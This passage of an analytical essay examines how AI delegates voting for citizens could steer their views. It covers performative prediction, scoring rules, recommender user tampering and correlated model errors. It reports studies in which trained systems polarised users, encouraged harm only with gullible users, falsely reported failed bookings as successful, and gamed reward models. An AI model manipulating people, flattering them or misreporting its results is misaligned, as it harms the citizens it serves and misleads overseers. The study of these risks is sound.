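p = 0.6 + 0.5(f − 0.6) = 0.3 + 0.5f

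We count a yes as 1 and a no as 0, and measure error as the squared difference between the vote and the forecast. To retrain, the developer sets the next forecast to the share of yes votes it has just observed. If the first forecast is 1, the next three are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.65, and each round halves the distance to 0.6. A forecast of 0.6 is stable because 60% of citizens then vote yes. The forecast misses by 0.4 for those who vote yes and by 0.6 for the others, so the expected squared error per vote is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24.

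If the delegates instead forecast 1 and keep that forecast, support rises to 0.8. The forecast is right for 80% of citizens and off by 1 for the other 20%, so the expected error is 0.20. The delegate that tells everybody they are certain to vote yes is more accurate, and it has moved 20 in every 100 citizens from no to yes.

The expected squared error has two parts, (p − f)² + p(1 − p). The first comes from the gap between the forecast and the share who vote yes. The second comes from giving the same forecast to people who vote differently, and it is largest when they split evenly. Forecasting 1 raises the first part from 0 to 0.04 but cuts the second from 0.24 to 0.16 by making citizens vote more alike. With a baseline of 40%, the best forecast would be 0, which would push support down to 20%. Steering in this example therefore enlarges whichever majority already exists. With a baseline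 of 50%, every forecast has the same error, 0.25.

The gain depends heavily on how strongly the forecast influences people. The table keeps baseline support at 60% and varies how far support moves towards the forecast, as a share of the gap between the baseline and the forecast. The stable forecast is always 0.6, with an error of 0.24.

| Share of the way moved | Forecast with the lowest error | Resulting support | Error |
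|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.2399 |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.2378 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.2320 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.2000 |

When a delegate has weak influence, steering barely improves accuracy or changes anyone's vote. A pull of about 0.35, as in the joke-rating experiment, would put a delegate between the second and third rows, although people rating jokes have little reason to resist influence.

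Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's (2023) survey of the field, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, describes two ways to lower performative risk. Learning means fitting the present data better, and steering means moving people towards data that are easier to fit. In the example, on the votes collected under a forecast of 0.6, a forecast of 1 has an error of 0.40, compared with 0.24 for the forecast of 0.6. A developer who tested both on these stored votes would reject the forecast of 1, but would prefer it after comparing the two in live use. Whether real delegates end up making such forecasts depends on what their makers reward.

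Stability doesn't guarantee that a delegate is neutral, either. The stable forecast equals the baseline here only because a forecast of 0.6 leaves support where it was. Suppose the delegates also send a briefing that adds 5 percentage points to support, whatever the forecast. Support becomes 0.35 + 0.5f, and retraining settles at a forecast of 0.7. As in the two-equation model, the forecast then matches the observed support, so comparing the two doesn't reveal that support is 10 points above the baseline. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data never contradict them.

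### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

The first quantity, ε, is the sensitivity of the distribution map, which is the most the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. For a delegate, it measures how suggestible citizens are. In the road-charge example, ε is 0.5 because support moves half a point for each point of change in the forecast.

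Strong convexity, γ, measures how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from the best fit. If γ is close to zero, many different models of a citizen fit her votes almost equally well, and retraining after a small change in her votes can produce a very different model. Smoothness, β, limits how much a slight change in the data can change the correction made in training. If β is high, a few altered answers can greatly change the delegate's model.

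One round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If that number is below 1, the distance shrinks every round, and retraining reaches the same stable model from any starting point. For squared error and a single forecast, β and γ both equal 2, so this condition holds if citizens move by less than one point for each point of change in the forecast. The factor in the example is 0.5, so each round halved the forecast's distance from 0.6.

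If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is always 0 if the forecast is at least one half, and always 1 if it is lower. In a vote that worked this way, everybody would vote no when told that yes is likely, and yes when told that it isn't. Retraining would alternate between forecasts of 1 and 0 and be completely wrong each time. A forecast of one half has the lowest risk because, although it never matches the votes, its squared error is only 0.25.

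Weak influence also keeps the stable and optimal models close together. Perdomo and colleagues show that the distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how much the error can change when one data point changes. In the road-charge example, this maximum distance is 0.5, and the actual distance is 0.4, from 0.6 to 1.

A developer can easily check whether a model is stable by retraining it and seeing whether it changes, but checking whether it is optimal would require knowing how citizens would respond to every other model. The convergence condition remains standard. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) uses it for systems that observe only some outcomes, much as a delegate gets no answer from citizens it decides not to consult. For a delegate built on a large language model, the condition is a useful guide but may not guarantee convergence, because a neural network's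 error is not usually strongly convex in its parameters. Some newer results put the conditions on the model's outputs instead, which neural networks can satisfy more easily.

### What the basic theory leaves out

Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model always produces the same data, whatever came before it. Suppose delegates tell citizens for three years that the citizens are certain to vote yes, then lower the forecast to a 60% chance. Under this assumption, support returns to 60% at once, as if citizens had never heard the earlier forecasts.

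*Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) replaces the distribution map with a transition map, so that new data depend on the previous data as well as the deployed model. In one version, only a share of people respond to a new model in each round. In another, some groups respond to the current model while others still respond to older ones, as might happen if some citizens read every notice and others open one a month. Retraining now has to reach a stable pair, meaning a pattern of data that has stopped changing and a model that fits it best.

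This makes convergence harder. Brown and colleagues give an example with squared error in which the new outcome contains ε times the old outcome plus ε times the forecast. The forecast is a copy of the old outcome, so the old outcome counts twice, and retraining converges only if ε is below 0.5 instead of 1. The first version of Marta's model, with its many resting points, just misses this condition. Her old view and the delegate's estimate contribute shares that add up to 1, so they can't both be below 0.5.

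Memory also affects how soon steering reduces the delegates' error. Suppose only half of the citizens in the road-charge example respond in each round, and the others keep their previous view. If the delegates switch from a forecast of 0.6 to a constant forecast of 1, support rises from 60% to 70%, 75%, 77.5% and eventually 80%. The expected error is 0.30 in the first round and 0.25 in the second, compared with 0.24 for the stable forecast. It falls to 0.225 in the third, and by the fifth round the total error is lower than if the delegates had stayed at 0.6. A developer would probably reject the new model if they judged it on the next vote alone, but might keep it if they looked at a year of votes.

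Research on performative prediction is still mostly theoretical. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* and know of no work that has built a distribution map by deploying a series of models on real people and recording the people's responses. This would be slow and expensive, and in some cases unethical. A few studies use real-world experiments, but most take an existing dataset and add an invented rule for how people react.

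The most common rule for how people respond to a model comes from strategic classification, in which people change their features to get a decision they want. For example, a loan applicant might close a credit card to look more reliable, without becoming any more likely to repay. This rule fits delegates poorly because citizens who respond to a delegate change how they will vote, usually without trying to influence the model. Experiments based on the rule are therefore weak evidence of how citizens would respond.

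Outcome performativity fits better. It is a special case in which a prediction changes the outcome but not the description it was based on. The usual example is a school that gives extra help to pupils whom a model expects to drop out. But this special case still assumes that each person responds only to her own prediction, and Marta may talk to her neighbour about his. Her vote this month also becomes part of her description next month, so a prediction that changes her vote also changes her later description.

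Learning how people respond to predictions is also difficult. If a single model makes all the predictions, everyone with Marta's description gets the same forecast, so the data don't show how she would have voted after a different one. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe this as a lack of coverage. Competing delegates would make the problem harder, because a citizen who uses one may hear predictions from others. Models with several deployers converge under some conditions and behave chaotically under others.

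### Published forecasts that come true

Any totals that Hidalgo's system published would be forecasts that every citizen could see. Researchers studied such forecasts long before performative prediction became a topic in machine learning. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was generally impossible, because people would react to a published forecast and make it wrong.

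Two papers published in 1954 showed that a public forecast can come true even though people react to it, as long as the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote about prices, and Herbert Simon wrote about election forecasts that draw voters towards the likely winner or the underdog.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a simple version of the argument. Let R(f) be the share who vote yes after a forecast of f is published. Since R is a share, R(0) is at least 0 and R(1) is at most 1, so R(f) − f is zero or more at f = 0 and zero or less at f = 1. If R has no jumps, R(f) − f must be zero at some f from 0 to 1, and publishing that forecast makes it come true. The argument provides no method for finding that forecast.

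Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that a forecaster can efficiently find forecasts that match outcomes on average after people react to them. By choosing forecasts partly at random, the forecaster can do this even when a small change in the forecast causes a sudden change in behavior. If everyone does the opposite of what the forecast suggests, for example, the forecaster could pick 49.9% or 50% with equal probability. Citizens vote yes after the first and no after the second, so over many votes the average yes share is about 50%, as forecast. But Perdomo also shows that such forecasts can have the highest possible performative risk, which is the expected loss after people react to the forecast. They may be right on average while explaining none of the differences between votes.

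Several different forecasts may also be self-fulfilling. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper whose AI forecasts the risk of a bank run, which rises as more readers withdraw their money. In the paper's example of how readers respond, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each match the risk that results from publishing them. Under repeated retraining, any forecast that starts below 60% ends at 10%, and any that starts above 60% ends at 90%. A forecaster could be honest in either case and still bear much of the responsibility for whether the bank ends up at low or high risk.

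### Forecasts that defeat themselves

People can also move away from a forecast. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) models an election in which a candidate's supporters stay at home when victory looks certain, so confident forecasts pull the result towards an even split. If we treat Chan's numbers as shares of the vote and start from a candidate with 70% support, a published forecast of 90% cuts the share to about 57%, and a forecast of 70% cuts it to 67%. The forecast that comes true is about 67.5%, so the 1954 result holds here too.

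Delegates that vote by default would weaken this effect, because they would still vote on behalf of citizens who stopped paying attention. Citizens might instead stop correcting their delegates once the result looked certain.

Marta might also resent being told what she thinks, and vote the other way to prove the delegate wrong. Suppose support for road charges falls by half a point for each point that the forecast rises above 0.6, so that p = 0.9 − 0.5f. Starting from a forecast of 1, repeated retraining gives forecasts of 0.4, 0.7, 0.55 and 0.625, which alternate below and above 0.6 but get closer to it. If support fell by more than one point for each point the forecast rose, the swings would grow. Steering can reduce the error slightly even when people react against the forecast. The best forecast is 0.575, which understates support and so raises it to about 61%.

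The evidence that published forecasts change how people vote is fairly weak. In *Price as Focal Point*, a paper on election betting markets, Nechepurenko (2026) reports that earlier research found mixed effects on voters and stronger effects on donors, party officials and journalists. A delegate's private message to Marta predicts her own vote rather than everyone else's, so this research is more useful for judging Hidalgo's published totals than for judging private messages.

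In the worst self-defeating cases, no forecast can be right. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of officials who impose social distancing whenever Covid cases are forecast as likely to rise. If distancing always works, a forecast of many cases leads to few, and a forecast of few leads to many. The solution is to make a conditional forecast, with one prediction for what happens if officials act and another for what happens if they don't. Both can be right, because the forecast affects the number of cases only through what the officials do.

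A delegate could similarly predict how Marta would vote with and without a briefing from it. This works only if the predictions influence her solely by determining whether she gets the briefing. If the delegate also shows her a prediction, that prediction influences her directly, and the conditional forecasts lose their advantage.

### Scoring rules for honest forecasts

A scoring rule gives a forecaster a score based on the forecast and the outcome. It is strictly proper if the forecaster can expect the best score only by reporting its true belief. Squared error is strictly proper, as is the logarithmic score that developers normally use to train language models. But the proofs assume that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. In the road-charge example, a forecaster that minimises squared error forecasts 100% while expecting 80% to vote yes.

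Chan shows that under every strictly proper rule, the forecaster can raise its expected score by shading its report unless the true probability is 0, one half or 1. This holds both when outcomes drift towards the forecast and when confident forecasts are self-defeating. Chan also adds audits, with an expected fine that grows with the distance between the forecast and the true probability. The road-charge example is a case of Chan's drift model. If the expected fine is k/2 times the squared distance from 0.6, the best forecast is 0.6 + 0.1/k, which is 0.8 when k = 0.5, 0.7 when k = 1 and 0.61 when k = 10. Larger fines bring the forecast closer to the true probability, but no finite fine makes the two equal.

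Chan proposes a flat payment combined with audits. Because the payment doesn't depend on accuracy, the forecaster gains nothing by misreporting and risks a fine. This might work for a human expert on a salary, but Chan admits it is unclear how to fine an algorithm. The auditor also needs some idea of the true probability, which for a delegate would mean knowing citizens' baseline views. A flat payment gives the forecaster no reason to learn more about those views.

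Researchers don't entirely agree on what makes a forecast honest. Chan treats any departure from the original probability as a misreport, while Oesterheld and colleagues call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster expects after making it. By Chan's standard, the honest forecast in the election with 70% support is 70%, even though it turns out wrong, and the accurate forecast of 67.5% is a misreport. A citizen might reasonably want both numbers from her delegate, one for what she would have thought without the forecast and one for how she will probably vote.

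Oesterheld and colleagues reach a similar conclusion to Chan's for a much wider range of responses to a forecast. Under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the highest expected score is almost never accurate once people have responded to it. For yes-or-no questions, they find scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to an accurate one as desired, provided there is a known limit on the forecast's influence. These rules must penalize an error near one probability enormously more than the same error near another. A model trained this way might predict well when support is near two-thirds but badly when it is near one half, where a delegate most needs to be right.

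With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can do even this. The unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to the forecast's influence when that influence is small. This limit applies to a delegate that chooses between several parties or, like Habermolt's agents, ranks statements. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random cases with five outcomes. The straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the real probabilities averaged 0.10.

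They recommend training the system differently, so that it treats the outcome as fixed while it adjusts the forecast to fit. Repeated retraining works this way. It rewards forecasts that come true but doesn't reward the forecaster for influencing people, although its forecasts still influence them. In the road-charge example, it leads to a forecast of 0.6 instead of 1. A developer that ignored its delegate's influence would therefore get a more honest forecast than one that accounted for that influence to reduce the error.

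Another approach, suggested by Boeken and colleagues, is to score only the gap between the forecast and the real probability. For squared error, that means keeping (p − f)² and dropping p(1 − p), the part that steering reduced. The forecast of 0.6 has an error of 0 and the forecast of 1 has an error of 0.04, so the developer no longer gains by steering. The developer can't observe p, but it can estimate the gap from two citizens who received the same forecast and voted independently. If their votes are y₁ and y₂, the product of their errors, (y₁ − f)(y₂ − f), averages (p − f)².

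This measure needs groups of citizens with similar descriptions, since Marta votes on each bill only once. It also gives a perfect score to any forecast that comes true, so the newspaper's AI would score equally well for forecasting a 10% risk of a bank run or a 90% risk.

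## Incentives to make citizens easier to predict

A delegate can change Marta's view even if nothing rewards it for doing so. This accidental influence may push her in different directions on different bills. The problem is more serious if changing citizens improves the delegate's score, as it did when a forecast of 1 reduced the error in the road-charge example. Training or competition could then strengthen the influence without anyone intending it.

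How likely a delegate is to make citizens easier to predict depends on what its score measures and who acts on that score. A developer might train a model only to fit answers citizens have already given, or reward it when citizens approve of its actions. If citizens can choose between competing delegates, their choices also determine which ones stay in use, however developers trained them.

### Training on past answers

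Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 recorded votes about parking fees. The model's predictions cannot change those votes, so it can lower its error only by fitting them better. It may still influence citizens by accident once it is in use, but the training does not favour more persuasive models.

A developer can easily lose this protection. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive hidden if a system doesn't act on it, even though doing so would improve the system's performance. In one of the paper's tests, a learner repeatedly predicted two random numbers that both averaged zero, so the best guess for each was zero. But guessing above 0.5 for one number made the other easier to predict in the next round. Learners trained in the ordinary way almost never exploited this.

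The researchers then kept the task and the measure of error the same, but trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. With a large population, the learners often started making bad guesses about one number to make the other more predictable.

Developers of a delegate might do something similar without thinking of it as training. They could test several versions with real citizens and keep the most accurate. If they measure accuracy after the briefings, they will tend to keep persuasive versions, even if they trained every version only on past answers.

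Judging a system on immediate results doesn't always prevent this either. In another test, one action gave the learner a higher reward now but a lower one in the next round, and the other action did the reverse. The researchers set the learner to consider only its current reward, but a standard algorithm called Q-learning still settled on the action with the delayed benefit in three of five runs. The learner tended to repeat its actions, so it credited its current action with a benefit that came from taking the same action a step earlier. A delegate that sends persuasive briefings every month could make the same error, because some of this month's approval results from last month's briefing.

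A delegate's accuracy may also rise because the citizens it predicts worst stop using it. Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site whose recommendations affected both users' interests and how often they came back. Copying the most accurate recommenders improved accuracy faster, but users' interests also changed more, and usually only one type of user was left after a few hundred steps. The researchers built both effects into the simulation, so it can't show how large they would be in practice.

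### Training on approval

In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The obvious reward for a delegate is the citizen's agreement, which it can earn by predicting her view correctly or by changing it.

The incentive grows if training counts rewards over a long period. Suppose there is one vote a month and a 70% chance that Marta approves of her delegate's vote. The delegate could spend a month persuading her that clean air should always come before convenience. The messages irritate her, so the chance of approval falls to 50% that month, but afterwards she is easier to predict and the chance rises to 90%. The delegate gains nothing from this over two months, but over a year it can expect 10.4 approvals instead of 8.4.

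*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) defines this behavior without referring to the system's intent. Under its definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if it sometimes makes a recommendation that it would not have learned from the same training in a world where recommendations couldn't change users. Marta's delegate meets this definition if it sends the clean-air messages only because they change her.

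In one simulation, a recommender showed each user 30 political articles from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. One user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. The researchers assumed that articles from the opposing side make people favour their own side more. The recommender learned to identify a user's side, show mostly articles from the opposing side, and then, in the second half of the session, show the articles that the newly polarised user wanted. It did this to left-wing and right-wing users, but not to the centrist, because it couldn't polarise them.

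A much simpler recommender, which tried sources at random for a while and then stuck with the most popular, earned similar rewards, so the polarising strategy was hardly necessary. Training still produced it repeatedly. The simulation can't show whether real users would respond to opposing articles in this way.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, looked for a way to remove the incentive. Simulated users with certain tastes made more consistent choices, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement pushed nearly all users towards one of these tastes. One that considered only the next choice did the same to a lesser degree.

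As a remedy, they learned from past records how users' preferences change, and used this to predict the effect of a new recommender before deployment. They compared the predicted preferences with those of two versions of the user that they considered fairly safe: the user at the start, and the user after seeing random recommendations. They then trained the recommender to choose items that both versions would also like.

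| Recommender trained for the long term | Engagement | Value by the user's initial preferences | Value by preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The loss of engagement is about 30%, which Carroll and colleagues call slight but few companies would accept voluntarily. The penalty also depends on a good model of how people change. The researchers' learned model of users estimated the unpenalised recommender's value at 1.28 by users' initial preferences, when the true value was −0.08. The learned model still ranked the penalised recommender higher.

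These are small simulations from 2020 to 2022, and their designers set them up so that a system could score higher by changing its users. They show that ordinary training methods can find such a strategy, but not how often one would be available to real delegates.

### Which of Marta's preferences should count

Suppose Marta opposes road charges in January, but her delegate's briefings make her a firm supporter by December. She now approves of the votes it cast for the charges, and of the briefings too. Anyone who wants to reward the delegate for serving her has to decide whether to go by her views in January or in December. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their framework, a person's reward function scores each thing the AI does, and it can change, partly because of the AI.

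Judging the delegate by Marta's earlier preferences gives it a reason to keep them from changing, even though it seems to remove any reason to change them. If Marta came to support the charges after talking to a doctor about asthma, the delegate would score best by voting against them anyway, and perhaps by talking her out of her new view. Asking her again every few months may not help, because she will repeat her old preference if the delegate has kept her from changing it. Serving earlier preferences can also lead to an outcome the person hates. Carroll and colleagues adapt philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life. An assistant that served only his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

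People often understand their interests better in hindsight, which is a reason to judge by Marta's later preferences. But this standard permits any influence, as long as she approves in the end. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this standard, because people rate a response after it has had a chance to persuade them.

The remaining option is to judge each vote by what Marta thinks at the time, which is roughly what a monthly "agree" button does. This rule rewarded the clean-air campaign, even though it seems to respect her most. In an example from the paper, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. The system loses 100 points the first time it shows them to him, but this turns him into a believer, and the system gains 100 points each time it shows them again. A system that adds up Bob's reactions as they happen will convert him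 if it has at least three steps.

A system that looks only one step ahead would not convert Bob, but it could still influence people in other harmful ways. Clickbait gets an immediate click and reduces trust only later, so a short-sighted system will use it, while a long-sighted one may not. Counting only today's taps could encourage a delegate to write loaded summaries, while counting a year of taps could encourage it to make Marta's political views simpler.

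Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find faults in all of them. The most cautious allows the AI to act only if, under every set of preferences the person might come to have, they would rate the result at least as highly as the AI doing nothing. Marta might come to want either a yes or a no vote on road charges, so a delegate following this rule would have to abstain. It would be safe, but of little use on bills where people could change their minds.

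### What feedback does to language models

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models that played the users. In one task, users asked political questions that hinted at their opinions. The model already tended to agree with them, and training made it agree strongly even with extreme views.

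In another task, the model played a therapist. Most of the simulated users rewarded sensible advice, but 2% were gullible and gave good ratings when it encouraged harmful behavior. The model learned to recognise these users and encouraged harmful behavior only with them. Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) showed no difference from the original model, presumably because they contained few cues that would trigger the behavior.

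Safeguards helped only in part. In one task, a model booking tickets with a faulty tool learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. When the researchers removed from the training data conversations that another AI judged harmful, the model stopped lying but began to discourage people from booking. A delegate that is bad at predicting Marta's views on housing could likewise avoid negative feedback by persuading her that housing bills aren't worth her time.

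Nobody knows how well these results would carry over to real citizens, and the model is far weaker than current ones. However, a delegate would be able to use information about who is giving the feedback and what has worked on that person before, which most AI systems lack when paid raters judge their answers.

More recent work has found that longer conversations don't solve the problem. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained a model in multi-turn conversations with simulated users and used a second model to score its replies. The scores kept rising after conversation quality, as measured by a separate evaluation, had begun to fall. The trained model learned tricks such as asking several questions at once and offering a choice of ready-made answers. Both could distort the answers that a delegate records.

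Sycophancy can make citizens more committed to the positions they already hold, though it doesn't move them to new ones, and committed citizens are easier to predict. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with users' incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average, and it made little difference whether the user claimed to be an expert. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier research in which agreeable models made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and people rated those models more highly. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) also found that people clearly preferred models that validated them, which gives companies a reason to supply such models.

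The largest experiment on actual decisions had a contrary result. In Conlon and Schwardmann's (2026) *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, 1,500 people made choices in economic and social tasks, including one on support for public policies. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it, but on average it still moved people away from their initial leanings, bringing the two sides closer by 0.22 standard deviations. Most of the experts the researchers surveyed had expected the opposite.

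A likely explanation is that even a biased list of arguments contained some that people hadn't considered. When the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic, the two sides converged less, but they didn't end up further apart than people who had no chat. Participants also found this version less useful and less enjoyable. Users may therefore like validation only up to a point, which would reconcile this result with the preference in the 2025 study.

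This result is good evidence against assuming that every agreeable delegate will drive its citizen to an extreme. But a chatbot that draws people towards the same answer still makes them easier to predict. The participants were also making separate decisions in a single experiment, and nobody was retraining the chatbot on their approval.

### Selection in a marketplace

Hidalgo's marketplace of prediction algorithms means that citizens don't have to rely on a single company, and the system can publish estimates of each algorithm's accuracy and popularity. But the marketplace also resembles the experiment in which researchers kept copying the best-scoring learners, except that citizens do the copying when they choose an algorithm.

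Suppose Algorithm A predicts citizens' baseline views correctly 75% of the time and has no influence on those views. Algorithm B is right only 65% of the time, but its explanations persuade 40% of the citizens it misjudges to agree with its predictions. Assume for simplicity that nobody reacts against a prediction.

| Out of 100 votes | Algorithm A | Algorithm B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline views predicted correctly | 75 | 65 |
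| Views that change to match the prediction | 0 | 14 |
| Predictions that citizens confirm | 75 | 79 |
| Errors that citizens notice | 25 | 21 |

B appears more accurate, although it knows citizens less well. Suppose both algorithms start with the same number of users, and each month a tenth of the users who notice an error switch to the other algorithm. B's share settles at only about 54%. If those users instead switch to whichever algorithm has the higher published accuracy, nobody leaves B and everyone eventually uses it.

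B's maker may have wanted only to write clear explanations. If k is the share of baseline views an algorithm gets right and q is the share of misjudged citizens it persuades, its apparent accuracy is k + q(1 − k). Raising k by one percentage point therefore raises apparent accuracy by 1 − q points, so the more persuasive an algorithm is, the less its maker gains from understanding citizens better. The increase is a full point for A and 0.6 for B, and it would be 0.2 for an algorithm that persuaded 80% of the citizens it misjudged.

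Selection can work only if algorithms differ in how persuasive they are, but that seems likely, since even two versions of GPT-4o differed noticeably.

### Operators with interests of their own

The delegate described so far gains from making Marta predictable, whichever side she ends up on, but the people who run it may prefer one side. A car maker that owned a delegate service would lose sales if road charges spread, and a governing party that supplied an official delegate would benefit if citizens came to support its bills. Such an operator could disguise deliberate persuasion as ordinary prediction. Suppose half of the citizens without a settled view would vote yes if left alone. If the delegate predicts yes for all of them and persuades 40% of the other half, its predictions will reach a respectable 70% accuracy.

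Even an operator with no interest in politics has commercial reasons to train a delegate on citizens' approval. Williams and colleagues point out that user feedback costs a company nothing, and that training for satisfaction or engagement can increase use of the product. A delegate would also need to consult a predictable citizen less often, which she would probably see as good service.

### Whether competition would correct this

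Supporters of delegates can reply that citizens would leave a delegate that manipulated them. Hidalgo wants people to keep their data in personal stores that they control, so that they can switch delegates without starting again. Independent experts could also inspect delegates built on open models. Competition can also reduce a forecaster's power over events. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the example of a traffic service used by millions of drivers. Its predictions would affect traffic less if a rival took some of its users.

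This reply works for errors that citizens can see. If a delegate votes against something Marta feels strongly about, or pesters her with obvious propaganda, she will notice and may well stop using it. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants disliked the more flattering chatbot, which suggests that users reject some kinds of excess.

But a citizen whose view has changed sees no error that would make her switch. In the two-algorithm example, 35 of B's 100 predictions were wrong about people's baseline views, but citizens notice only 21 of these errors. The 14 they don't notice are the ones where B did the most to change what people think. More competitors would not reveal those errors. They also would not reduce B's influence over its own users, as a rival reduces a traffic service's influence, because a private message to Marta can influence her just as much if nobody else uses the same delegate.

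Comparing algorithms could even mislead her. Suppose B has changed 14 of every 100 of its users' views before they try A. If the two algorithms' mistakes are unrelated, A will match only 68% of their current views, while B matches 79%. A's score is lower partly because it correctly predicts some views they held before B changed them. A portable record makes switching easier, but it also gives the next delegate all the answers that the last one helped to produce.

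Open models would help more if outsiders could also see how citizens respond. A model's parameters alone don't show how persuasive its briefings are. Testing can also miss bad behavior that affects few users, since the therapist model behaved well with 98% of its users. Williams and colleagues note that finding such behavior requires testing a model on the kinds of conversations it trained on, which normally only the developer can do. A marketplace could instead rank algorithms by how well they predict answers that citizens gave before hearing any prediction, which would put A ahead of B.

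## How shared models narrow opinion across a population

Ranking algorithms by accuracy leaves out whether they make the same mistakes, which can matter more in a vote than how many mistakes they make. Suppose a million citizens vote on road charges through delegates, and 48% of them would vote yes if they voted themselves. If each delegate has an independent 10% chance of casting the wrong vote, about 48,000 yes votes become no and 52,000 no votes become yes. The yes share rises to 48.4%, so the bill still fails.

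Now suppose the delegates vote correctly for nine citizens in ten but have no useful information about the rest, and their shared model defaults to yes. They get only about 5% of votes wrong, half as many as before. But every mistake adds a yes vote, which raises the yes share to 53.2% and passes the bill.

Delegates probably share defaults, since Habermolt's agents wrote very similar opinions from memory and the four models that Fulay and colleagues tested all leaned liberal. A shared default can also change what citizens think, if delegates repeat it in their briefings to everyone and then learn from citizens' answers.

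### How much independence is left

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, use a formula for how many independent agents a group is worth:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

In one experiment, copies of a small language model bet against one another on questions with one right and one wrong answer. The correlation between two copies' errors was about 0.70, so ten copies were equivalent to only 1.4 independent ones. Markets with up to 40 copies were no more accurate than a single copy working alone. Much of the correlation came from the stage of training that teaches a model to give the answers people prefer. In one family of models, that stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80.

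Delegates' errors should be less correlated than this, because each delegate has a different description of a different person. But with many delegates, even a tiny correlation can make the total much less accurate. If ρ is 0.01, the errors of a million delegates average out only as well as those of 100 independent ones. If each delegate is wrong a quarter of the time, equally often in both directions, the total would typically be off by about 5 percentage points, compared with 0.05 points if the errors were independent.

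Using models from different companies adds less diversity than one might expect, because the models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Spiro puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

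These figures may exaggerate how much the models depend on one another. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models can agree more than chance predicts simply because the same questions are hard for both. A surprising event, for example, makes nearly all forecasters wrong in the same direction. But errors in the same direction do the same damage to a vote whatever their cause.

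### Confidence without new facts

Shared errors become harder to correct if people and an AI treat each other as independent sources. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model this with one AI adviser and N − 1 people. All of them are trying to estimate the same number, which could be the percentage by which road charges would cut traffic. The model repeats three steps:

1. Everyone, including the AI, makes a new measurement with some random error. The average of an agent's own measurements is its private estimate.
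2. The people tell the AI their overall beliefs, and it combines these with its private estimate.
3. The AI tells the people its overall belief, and each of them combines it with their own private estimate.

When agents combine two beliefs, they give more weight to the more confident one and add their confidences, where confidence means precision (the reciprocal of the variance). This would be correct if the beliefs came from separate evidence. But the AI's belief already includes what Marta told it, so she counts her own earlier opinion as new support for that opinion. She then reports her increased confidence to the AI, which counts it again.

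Two trust terms determine how much opinion narrows. λ₁ is the share of each person's stated confidence that the AI accepts, and represents how strongly it learns from users. λ₂ is the share of the AI's confidence that each person accepts. A value of 1 means treating the other's belief as equally reliable to one's own, and 0.1 means counting only a tenth of the other's confidence.

If each person starts with one unit of confidence, the AI receives (N − 1)λ₁ units, and each person then gets back (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ units. The threshold is therefore

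(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1

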